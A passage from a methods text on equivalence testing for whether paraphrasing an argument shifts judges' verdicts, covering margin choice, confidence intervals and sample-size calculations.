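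If one paraphrase shifts verdicts by 25 points, people who haven't seen that result should recheck whether it preserves the argument's meaning. They should review it alongside several ordinary paraphrases so that they don't know which one prompted the check. A new group of judges should also evaluate it, because the most extreme of many noisy estimates usually overstates the true effect.

### When the verdicts barely shift

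Finding no significant difference between versions does not show that judges are insensitive to wording. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often make this kind of mistake. Suppose the average scores of two groups of 40 judges differ by two points. With the same standard deviation as before, 25 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from −9 to +13, so the result is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as 13 points.

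*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero. An equivalence test checks whether the data can rule out a difference big enough to matter. The experimenter first chooses the smallest effect of interest, Δ, then runs two one-sided tests of whether the true difference is above −Δ and below +Δ. If both succeed at the 5% level, the versions count as practically equivalent. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes how to do this in practice by checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

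In the example with 40 judges per group, the 90% interval runs from about −7 to +11 points, so the test fails with Δ at five points. With 500 judges per group and an observed difference of one point, the interval would run from about −1.6 to +3.6, and the test would succeed. A difference can be both statistically significant and practically equivalent to zero if it is reliably above zero but too small to matter.

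The choice of Δ should come from what the verdicts are for. In the earlier example of the stability assumption, with *K* = 5, keeping the final outcome within 0.10 means keeping the probability of a human "yes" within 0.02. To have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within two points when the true difference is zero, an experimenter would need about 10,300 yes-or-no verdicts per version, assuming about 60% are "yes". If judges report probabilities with a standard deviation of 25 points, about 2,700 per version would be enough, and a margin of five points would take about 430. (That would test average belief, not the share of "yes" answers.)

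Fixing Δ before collecting data matters because a wide enough margin makes any null result look like equivalence. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their two-point threshold only after seeing the first model's results. On the task of choosing the more relevant passage, 13 of 24 models had estimates smaller than their experiment could reliably detect, so the researchers didn't report that rewording had no effect there. For GPT-4.1, Xu and Gao's 95% interval for the change in accuracy after rewording the faulty step was −2.2 to +4.9 points, which rules out a change of more than five points but not a three-point increase.

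The experimenter has to put an upper bound on the spread between versions as well as show that the set is equivalent on average, because versions that raise verdicts can cancel those that lower them. Suppose twelve versions, each read by 40 judges, have average verdicts that vary exactly as much as chance predicts. The best estimate of the true standard deviation between versions is then zero, but the 95% upper bound is still nearly five points. Lowering that bound to between two and three points would take about 2,000 judges for that one argument, whether 40 judges read each of fifty versions or 160 read each of twelve.
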